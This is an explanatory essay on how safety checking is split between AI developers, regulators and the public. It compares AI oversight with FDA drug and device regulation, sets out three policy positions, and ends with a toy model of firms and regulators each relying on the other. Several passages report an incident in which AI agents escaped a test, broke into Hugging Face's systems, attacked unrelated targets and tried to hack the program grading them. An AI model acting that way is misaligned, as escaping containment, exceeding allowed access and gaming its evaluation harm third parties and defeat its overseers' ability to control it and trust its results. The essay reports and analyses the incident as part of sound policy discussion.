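# Responsibility gaps when AI developers expect regulators and society to catch dangers

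## How drugs, medical devices and advanced AI are checked

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangers before release. Many now also say that their own tests will miss some dangers, and that governments, auditors and the public have to help catch the rest. Governments often leave the checking to the companies, which have the engineers, the computers and the systems themselves. Each side therefore has some reason to rely on the other, which could make both less careful.

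A company that knows someone else will also test its new product might test it less than it would have alone. The second tester, knowing that the company has already run tests, might assume that it tested fully.

Internal safety effort is what a developer or manufacturer itself puts into finding and fixing dangers. An outside check is any test, review, inspection, audit or monitoring by someone else. Relaxation occurs when a company reduces its internal safety effort because it expects an outside check. Regulator deference occurs when a regulator accepts a company's data, tests or judgement in place of its own. Mutual reliance is relaxation and regulator deference at the same time.

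If a manufacturer drops a test because the regulator will run the same one, it saves money and nobody is worse off. But people can be harmed if the regulator has also skipped the test, assuming that manufacturers always run it.

Advanced AI is too new for anyone to know how often this happens. Medicine has a longer record. US law has required approval of new drugs since 1938 and has regulated how new medical devices enter the market since 1976, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Their results are hard to follow without knowing who checks what and who can sue whom when a check fails.

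### Drugs

In the US, drug companies normally run the trials of their own new drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency responsible for both drugs and devices, reviews the results. Before giving a new drug to people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the human trials. It then runs the trials or pays a contractor to run them, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA physicians, chemists and statisticians review the results, often redoing the analysis from the patient-level data, and the agency approves or refuses the drug.

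FDA inspectors also visit factories and some of the clinics that took part in the trials. Once the drug is on sale, the agency receives adverse event reports, which describe harm the drug may have caused. Doctors and patients can file these directly, but many come from the manufacturer, which must by law pass on the reports it receives.

The FDA mostly checks evidence that companies produce themselves. It can catch a bad analysis or a dirty factory, but it is much less likely to catch a harm that a company's trials were too short or too small to reveal.

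### Medical devices

Medical devices came under federal review much later than drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court describes the history and the resulting system in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) and *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). Until 1976 the states supervised new devices as they saw fit, and many hardly did. Between 1970 and 1974, about 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. Investigators had linked it to 16 deaths by the middle of 1975, and it had led to more than 500 lawsuits by early 1976. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976.

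Under the amendments, the FDA sorts devices by risk. According to its guide *Classify Your Medical Device*, it assigns each of about 1,700 generic device types to one of three classes.

| Class | Examples | Main controls | Usual route to market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I (low risk) | Elastic bandages, examination gloves | General controls, such as labelling rules | Most types need no review before sale |
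| II (moderate risk) | Powered wheelchairs, surgical drapes | General controls plus special ones, such as performance standards | 510(k) clearance |
| III (high risk) | Replacement heart valves, pacemaker pulse generators | General controls plus premarket approval | Premarket approval, with large exceptions |

The last column follows the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*. The two routes in it differ a great deal.

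Premarket approval is the strictest US review for devices and normally rests on clinical evidence. The manufacturer submits every safety study it knows of or should know of, a full description of the device's components and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA can ask for more data and consult a panel of outside experts. It approves the device if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, weighing likely benefit against likely harm, so it can approve a dangerous device if the alternative is worse. Under a related procedure for humanitarian devices, the agency approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children using it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission for any change that affects safety and must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions.

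Under 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the 1976 law, the FDA asks only whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold. Congress needed a route like this because it could not pull every existing device off the market while the FDA caught up, and it did not want to give the makers of those devices a monopoly. But if the older device was dangerous, an equivalent one may be too.

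FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a 510(k) clearance, according to figures that Congress heard in 1987 and the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in 1996. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), an economic study of devices that moved between classes, cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms in which the average cost to companies was $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for clearance.

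Most devices take the lighter route. Of roughly 1,100 Class III devices that reached the market between 1976 and 1983, nearly 1,000 came in as substantial equivalents. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices of all classes under 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32. Some of this is out of date. Congress tightened the system in 1990, and DRI (2017), an association of defence lawyers, argues that clearance has changed so much since the early 1980s that courts should reconsider it.

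In the European Union, the manufacturer of a medical device above the lowest risk class usually hires a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has authorised to certify devices. The notified body examines the technical file and audits the manufacturer's quality system. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can then sell the device across the EU. Because the manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, the notified body has a financial reason to keep the manufacturer as a customer.

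### Preemption and the compliance defence

Courts are another check on American manufacturers. A patient injured by a device can sue under state law, and the prospect of paying damages gives the manufacturer a reason to look for flaws before anyone gets hurt. Rogers cites an estimate that product liability costs device makers up to 3.8% of revenue.

Approval can weaken the threat of injury claims by giving a firm a compliance defence, which is legal protection gained by meeting a regulator's requirements. In the United States, the strongest form of this defence comes from preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law. The 1976 amendments forbid states to impose device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Congress plainly had state regulations in mind, California's above all. It was much less clear whether a jury's verdict also counted as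 a state "requirement", and in 1995 two federal appeals courts, in separate suits against the same manufacturer, disagreed about whether 510(k) clearance blocked injury claims.

Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared that lead in 1982, within about two months of Medtronic's notice. Medtronic argued that the clearance shielded it from her suit, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because clearance is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The Court reasoned that the FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety, so there was no federal design requirement for a jury to contradict. The FDA had itself told Medtronic in 1982 that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device", and that suggesting otherwise would be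 unlawful.

Charles Riegel's case had the opposite result. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery during heart surgery. The label warned against using the catheter in arteries like his, and his doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its rated 8. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't rely on those facts when it ruled against him 8 to 1. It held that premarket approval, which this catheter had, "is federal safety review". The FDA had examined this particular design and required Medtronic to stick to it, so a verdict that the design should have been safer would add a state requirement to the federal one. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists the claims that approval now blocks, including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling.

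A patient can still sue by showing that the manufacturer broke the FDA's own rules, because such a "parallel" claim adds no requirements to those rules. Someone injured by a fully compliant device cannot bring this kind of claim.

The justices' disagreement in *Riegel* is close to the general question about double checking. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, thought juries made a poor second check because they see the injured patient but not the patients the device helped, while the FDA weighs both. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had described approval and liability as separate layers of protection and warned that even very thorough review can miss a problem that appears with use. The law professor Vladeck had already taken Ginsburg's side in *Preemption and Regulatory Failure*, written while lower courts were still working out what *Lohr* meant,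 arguing that the threat of liability disciplines manufacturers in a way that regulation cannot. Both sides were reasoning about how manufacturers would behave without measurements, though economists have since used the ruling to get some.

Under the two rulings, manufacturers whose devices face the hardest review have the best protection in court. The manufacturer of an approved heart valve has this protection, while the manufacturer of an elastic bandage, which faces almost no review, does not. Cleared devices are in between. Rogers reports that many had substantial protection in the 1990s and that some still do. A change in a device's class can therefore remove one check and strengthen another at the same time, which makes these devices unusually useful for studying what manufacturers respond to.

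### The same chain for an AI model

The most capable AI models are again tested first by the company that trains them, called a frontier developer. Its staff try to get the model to help with cyberattacks or weapons, or to misbehave when it works unsupervised, and they add safeguards. The developer may then give outside evaluators access for a limited time, on negotiated terms. Government institutes do similar testing. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department and is meant to be independent, although PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally reporting to the White House. The businesses that build the model into their own products come next. They know the setting in which it will work but usually cannot examine the model itself. Users come last and encounter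 whatever problems everyone else has missed.

No US agency gives AI models anything like premarket approval, and as of November 2026 no federal law gave any agency that job. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The same section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would create a power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

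Some observers say that an approval system already exists in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points to events in the weeks after the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration allowed the wider launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the scheme a de facto preapproval regime.

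The government can stop the release of an AI model, and developers now plan around that. But this is very different from FDA review, where the agency must review an application for a heart valve and apply a standard that the manufacturer can read beforehand. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the AI framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If the government raises no objection, a developer learns very little about whether anyone looked for a given danger.

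### Unowned risks

A power to step in does not make anyone answerable for a danger. A risk is unowned when no single party has the duty, the means and the incentive to catch it. Duty is an obligation, in law or in a binding contract, to look for the danger and act on it. Means are the access, skill, time and authority to do so. A party has an incentive if it stands to lose something by missing the danger. If the duty, means and incentive are split among several parties, the parties can each do their part properly and still miss the danger.

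Medtronic was responsible for the risk from Lora Lohr's pacemaker lead. It had the engineers and the design files, Florida law required it to take reasonable care, and a patient could sue it for damages. The FDA had no duty to judge the safety of the design and spent about 20 hours on each clearance. If the Supreme Court had accepted Medtronic's argument that federal law barred such suits, the company would still have been able to make its leads safe but would have lost much of its incentive to do so, though not all, since doctors stop buying leads that fail.

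Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot on an AI developer's model, and the chatbot gives wrong doses only when it reads that hospital's style of notes. The developer could study the model but never sees the notes, and the hospital, which has the notes, cannot study the model. An outside evaluator tested whether the model would help with weapons, because that was what its contract covered. Unless a law or a contract says otherwise, none of these organizations has all three parts, even though none has been lazy.

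A small company may also have the duty and the means to find a flaw but too little incentive. It may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages it could owe. Bankruptcy caps its loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to look for flaws than it would give a large company.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related problem, "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He still argued for judging each official on what that person did and could have known. Thompson's problem concerns blame after the event, whereas an unowned risk exists beforehand, whether or not harm follows. It also does not depend on how many people are involved. Hundreds of people work on an approved heart valve, yet the law requires one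 manufacturer to report its failures. A danger that only one engineer has noticed can be unowned if reporting it is not that engineer's job and nobody else is looking.

The other related idea is the "responsibility gap", a phrase that the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004. Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways its makers could not have predicted, and on this view nobody can then justly be blamed. An unowned risk, however, can be predictable. The hospital's dosing error, for example, might be easy to predict for anyone who had both the model and the notes. The law can also make someone responsible for an unpredictable machine, for instance through strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for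 the harm even if it was not at fault. The two ideas overlap where prediction really is impossible, because nobody could then carry out a duty to catch the danger.

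## Three views of who should catch AI dangers

Most people who argue publicly about who should catch the dangers of advanced AI hold one of three views. The heads of the leading AI companies say the work must be shared because no company can do it alone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says the companies must answer for what they build. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says AI companies can't be left to supervise themselves and that public institutions should write the rules.

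These positions overlap. Some of the company heads, for instance, also want an outside body that could keep their own models off the market. The positions differ mostly on who should have the final say when a developer and an outsider disagree, and who bears the consequences if both were wrong.

### The work must be shared

Suppose a developer notices something worrying in a new model and delays its release by three months to study it. Its rivals keep releasing models in the meantime. The developer loses customers and the revenue that pays for its computers, and the delay protects almost nobody because the public uses rival models that may have the same problem.

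Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can lead to a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had written in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that they are progressing faster than their understanding is.

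OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the same complaint on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want competition to continue because they credit it with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But they want every competitor to accept the same limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want shared limits because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

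Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which has sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has had milder incidents, and Amodei thinks every leading developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

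The incident also supports the case for sharing responsibility because the victim was a company that had no part in the test. When a developer's mistake can harm anyone with an internet connection, those people have a reasonable claim to some say in how carefully the developer works.

Besides competition, the company heads have the problem that a company can't vouch for itself when it decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Even if everything it publishes is true, outsiders don't know what it left out. OpenAI's proposal has this problem. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring a model's progress by perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text, and OpenAI has begun to publish its figures. But the company calculates them on its internal code, as Faisal noted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), so outsiders can't check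 them.

Amodei wants each company to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies. Hassabis wants a new standards body to test models before release. The body would consult developers on its first tests but would later write tests they had never seen. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, deliberately or not, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

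All of them also argue that society should have a say, but they mean different things by this. When Hassabis writes that some questions can't be "left to technologists alone", he means questions about economics, values and the meaning of life after AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person). Technical experts would still do the safety testing. Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Amodei wants society to have a say in how people use the technology, and thinks a slower pace would leave time for public debate. None of them asks the public to find flaws in a model, so a country could debate superintelligence seriously and at length without anyone checking whether a particular model gives dangerous medical advice.

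The three chief executives also disagree about who should have the last word. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals in July:

| Proposer | Existing body used as a model | Who would have authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency that could block a release from its first day |
| Hassabis | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews that could become compulsory |
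| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies |

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would hand over their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that most of the body's board should be independent of the industry and that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year.

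Anthropic's founders hoped, roughly, that if their company behaved well, others would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes one way it works. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

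This pressure probably does spread some practices, particularly easy ones that impress job candidates. It is less likely to make a rival give up months of progress. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The November essay therefore outlines legislation and says that the risks depend on the people who build AI "and the societies that govern it".

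### Gradual release

OpenAI has an older argument for involving society that would hold even if the company had no rivals. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it later came to think that holding models back was the wrong practice. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, says that OpenAI wants to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that the world never has only "one shot to get it right". Altman wrote there that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

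According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the argument depends on whether AI progress is continuous. If progress came in one large jump, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from earlier ones, and would do best to treat even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI views progress as continuous, with each system helping developers prepare for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

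Under this plan the public adapts to each model and in effect helps test it, because real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, as it does with most software. But a developer that expects its users to find the remaining flaws has less reason to look for them before release. Drug trials also expand in stages, but the volunteers have agreed to take part in an experiment, and the FDA can stop a trial. Under gradual release as OpenAI first described it, the company itself decided when the world was ready for the next step.

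The same OpenAI document offers a partial answer by describing several layers of defence, arranged so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed. If two independent checks each miss one flaw in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. This calculation assumes that they tend to miss different flaws, and that each is as thorough as it would be without the other.

OpenAI still defends gradual release, but with more qualifications than before. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced and says it led the company to one of its most important discoveries. He then widens the idea into "resilience". A model might make it easier to create a new pathogen, for example, so society needs defences that work against any pathogen, and "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." He adds that this is not the company's "only safety strategy" and that it must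 also make its systems safe. In an August interview, he still said that "Society and the model will evolve together" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

By September OpenAI had shifted its emphasis towards what happens before release. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress. OpenAI had also begun to require an evaluation of each model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what people intend, before wide use even by its own staff. The first model evaluated under this requirement was Astra.

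The change makes sense after the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents involved were undergoing a test, so the company had no chance to get used to them first. Gradual release doesn't protect against a danger that arises inside the developer's laboratory. It also works less well as progress speeds up. Altman says society and technology need time to adapt to each other, and if Amodei is right about the pace since the summer, each new model leaves less time for that.

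### Developers must answer for what they build

Lehane opened that September article by saying that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. Less than two weeks later, Bessent gave the government's reply on CNBC. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), he described labs that warn of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event while also asking the government to take on their liability. He said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" and that the administration would not become their "liability shield".

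There is a good argument for this. Developers decide what to train, what a system can reach during a test, and when to release it, and they collect the revenue. If the government takes responsibility for accidents, the companies keep the gains from taking risks while the public bears the losses, which Bessent called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Bessent applied the same reasoning to the Hugging Face hack, holding OpenAI's management responsible for what its agents had done.

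It is less clear that the companies had asked for protection from lawsuits. Amodei's September plan starts with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies and then among governments. None of these three steps is immunity from injury claims. But a law can protect companies from lawsuits without anyone describing it that way, as the 1976 device law did in Charles Riegel's case. If Congress creates an approval process for AI models, either Congress or the courts will have to decide whether people can still sue the developer of an approved model.

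Bessent's remark about slowing down is true of each company separately. OpenAI paused in September, and on the day of the Altman and Brockman essay Amodei said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, according to Faisal. But these delays are short, and the companies want to slow down together. Amodei says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A government that tells each company to slow down by itself, without helping them do it jointly, leaves the problem of competition unsolved.

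Legal scholars have set out a theory of liability, which Bessent did not do in his interview. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of damages controls a risk better than rules set in advance. One consideration is whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk. A regulator that understands a product poorly will make some rules too strict and others too lax. A company that expects to pay for whatever harm it causes can use its engineers' knowledge to compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, so on this point Shavell's analysis favours liability.

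Two of Shavell's other considerations favor regulation instead. First, a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth. Second, victims may be unable to find out who hurt them. A person who loses their savings to fraud may never learn that a model wrote the messages, let alone which one.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil tried to repair the first weakness by proposing that developers be strictly liable for harm. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, usually by pointing to a precaution it should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution, release a model it knew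 to be risky, and owe nothing. Under strict liability it would owe damages anyway, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil would have courts collect some of the money earlier, from smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose that out of every 1,000 failures of a certain kind, 999 cause $1 million of damage each and one causes $1 trillion, which the developer could never pay. If a court adds about $1 billion in punitive damages to each of the other 999, the developer faces roughly the full expected cost of its failures and has a strong reason to prevent them. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them.

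The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of accident this proposal is meant for, since the damage was small and Amodei, at least, thinks more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. But a court would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree about such chances by factors of ten or more. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The punitive damages in the example are a thousand times the compensation. Weil's plan would therefore require judges to depart from settled practice, and perhaps from the Court's reading of the Constitution.

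Without such a change, refusing the companies a shield leaves existing law in place and gives no one a new duty to look for dangers. Existing law works best for moderate harms that are easy to trace, and it does very little about the extinction-level event in Bessent's example.

### An outside authority must come first

Wheeler's argument starts with who holds power. "Power does not regulate itself," Wheeler wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework*, a criticism of the Trump administration's plans. In Wheeler's view, either the companies that wield AI's power will write its rules, or democratic institutions answerable to the public will. Without rules, companies can "act unilaterally in their own interest", Wheeler wrote in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026). When the White House and the companies agreed on a voluntary accord in the autumn, Wheeler objected in *Trump's 'morally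 binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

This view doesn't assume that AI developers are dishonest. A company that judges its own model has to decide how large a danger is and how much danger is acceptable, and a lenient answer to either question lets it release the model sooner. Staff who want to be careful still work under managers with a launch date. Competition, the company heads' strongest argument for sharing the work, adds to this pressure and so is also a reason not to trust their own judgement.

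OpenAI concedes much of this. Lehane wrote that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks, and asked Congress to replace this arrangement with compulsory national requirements and independent verification. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also finds that competition is producing a race to the bottom on safety, and takes a recent run of resignations from the laboratories as a sign that competitive pressure is overriding safety. Every major developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates their work on risk. But membership is voluntary, and the group has no legal power over its members and no government supervisor. The article proposes compulsory membership, legal powers and government supervision, which would make the group a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, whose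 rules bind its members and need government approval.

Google's Kent Walker proposed a similar plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), in which an industry-backed body would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Someone who accepts Wheeler's argument should be wary of these plans, since the industry would pay the people who check it. EU notified bodies have this problem with medical devices. A single standards body would be safer than competing ones, because a developer couldn't switch to a more lenient rival. The industry as a whole could still underfund it, unless the law fixed the fees.

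*The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is more moderate. Its first condition for any federal law is that developers should not set safety standards alone, though it accepts that much of the expertise is inside the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator* emphasises who runs the tests. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations.

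The Council on Foreign Relations article also points out that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, which is the biggest practical obstacle to putting an outside authority first. A new agency could have a clear legal duty from its first day and still lack the staff, computers and tests to carry it out. It would probably borrow them from the developers, as Hassabis's standards body would do with its first tests. Such an agency would start with regulator deference and would need a plan to become independent.

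Wheeler acknowledges a different difficulty: lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. A law written around chatbots in 2023 would have barely addressed agents that hack their graders.

### The objection that safety rules favour large firms

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known attack on the companies' motives. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation for its own benefit.

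The economic argument behind the charge is sound. Filling in forms, hiring auditors and negotiating with officials cost a company about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so an expense that is minor for a large firm may put a small one out of business. Axios made this point about the three chief executives' plans. Their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires, while startups and open-source developers do not.

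The companies reply that the rules would not apply to small firms. Lehane wants federal requirements only for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, and Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. Two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already limit some provisions to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that such thresholds spare them, according to another Lawfare article, which recommends looking at what small companies actually experience.

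The reply is fairly convincing about compliance costs. In the survey Rogers cites, the average cost of premarket approval is enough to put a small device company with one product out of business. But training a frontier model costs so much that a firm able to afford it can probably afford an audit too. The rules will still affect some startups indirectly, for instance when a large customer asks every supplier for the same paperwork.

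Exemptions don't prevent a different kind of capture, in which large companies shape what the rules say. If three developers help write the tests, the tests may suit the way those three build models and may overlook dangers they would prefer not to discuss. Sacks and Wheeler both suspect that powerful companies will write rules for their own benefit. Sacks took this as a reason for fewer rules, while Wheeler takes it as a reason for someone else to write them. Wheeler's conclusion fits the suspicion better, because a company that would bend a public rule to suit itself has even more freedom when it writes a private one.

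### Where the views part

Four disagreements underlie the rest, and all of them are at least partly about facts.

One question is whether developers do less safety work when others also check for dangers. The case for sharing the work assumes that outside checks add to what developers already do. If each new check leads a developer to cut its internal safety effort by a similar amount, sharing achieves little, and Bessent would be right to worry about any arrangement that lets companies feel less responsible. People who think developers are already racing to the bottom have less reason to worry about such cuts, because a company that does little testing has little to cut. Settling the question would require measuring what firms spend on safety before and after an outside check is introduced.

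Wheeler's side has more at stake in whether regulators defer to developers. An agency that accepts the developer's tests and interpretation of the results is an outside authority in name only, and its approval might do harm if the public and the courts took it seriously. Liability suffers less from this problem because a court can demand internal documents and doesn't need to have understood the model beforehand, but it can rule only after harm has occurred.

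People also disagree about whether medicine is a fair guide. None of the three chief executives took the FDA as the main pattern for an AI regulator, and Axios reported that the Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI". One reason for doubt is that political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Another is that AI differs from a heart valve, which stays the same after approval and doesn't try to hack the people testing it. The two industries are much more alike in the managers who decide whether to pay for another test and the officials who decide whether to repeat it. Medicine may therefore be a better guide to how AI companies and regulators behave than to what AI products will do.

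The last disagreement is over whether a duty can be enforced. Many current promises can't be. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies respect the proposed limits, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Lehane says that OpenAI will slow or stop when its safety framework requires it, but OpenAI wrote that framework and can revise it. Amodei wants legislation for this reason. Bessent would rely on liability, which constrains a company only up to what it can pay. Even a good American law might not reach every dangerous model. In July, Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models, which anyone can download and no government could control, could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

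## When a second check weakens the first

A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate when an outside check leads a company to test less, and when that leaves the public worse off.

### A firm with a regulator behind it

Suppose a new product has one dangerous defect. The firm finds it before release with probability p, which the firm chooses by deciding how much to test. Testing costs kp²/2, where k is a fixed amount of money. Each extra percentage point of p costs more than the last, because a sensible firm runs its most productive tests first. If the defect reaches the public, the firm loses L in damages, recalls and lost sales.

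Without a regulator, the firm's expected cost is kp²/2 + (1 − p)L. This is lowest where the cost of slightly more testing, kp, equals the loss it prevents, L, so the firm chooses p = L/k. If k is $10 million and L is $8 million, the firm chooses p = 0.8, spends $3.2 million on testing, and misses the defect 20% of the time.

Suppose a regulator then examines the product and has probability q of catching a defect the firm missed. The firm loses L only if both miss the defect, so its expected cost becomes kp²/2 + (1 − p)(1 − q)L, and its best choice is p = (1 − q)L/k. If q is 0.5, half of the firm's misses no longer cost it anything, so it cuts p from 0.8 to 0.4. It now misses the defect 60% of the time and the regulator catches half of those misses, so the defect escapes 30% of the time, compared with 20% when there was no regulator.

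| Regulator's chance of catching what the firm missed | Firm's own chance of catching the defect | Defect escapes | Defect would escape if the firm had not cut back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 30% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 9% | 2% |

Adding the regulator reduces the number of defects that reach the public only if its catch rate, q, exceeds 0.75. Below that, the regulator catches fewer defects than the firm has stopped catching. The most defects reach the public when the regulator is mediocre, with q a little under 0.4.

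Letting more defects escape isn't always a net loss. At q = 0.5 the firm saves $2.4 million on testing, and its expected losses rise by only $0.8 million. If the firm pays for all the harm the defect does, society gains too, before counting the cost of the regulator. Society loses when the harm is much larger than what the firm pays, which with these numbers means more than $24 million per escaped defect, three times the firm's own loss. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies may face a gap between the harm they cause and what they pay for it, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

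### When the regulator also cuts back

So far the regulator has worked equally hard whatever the firm did. But a regulator has a budget too, and would rather not spend it repeating tests the firm has already run well. Suppose it has the same testing costs as the firm and suffers an equal loss, in blame and political trouble, if a defect escapes. It then chooses q = 0.8(1 − p), while the firm chooses p = 0.8(1 − q).

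Both equations hold only when p and q are each about 0.44. Each side then misses the defect 56% of the time, and the defect escapes both 31% of the time. If both had kept to 0.8, it would have escaped 4% of the time. Mutual reliance has therefore produced a worse result than the firm would have achieved with no regulator, even though each side has correctly guessed how hard the other is working.

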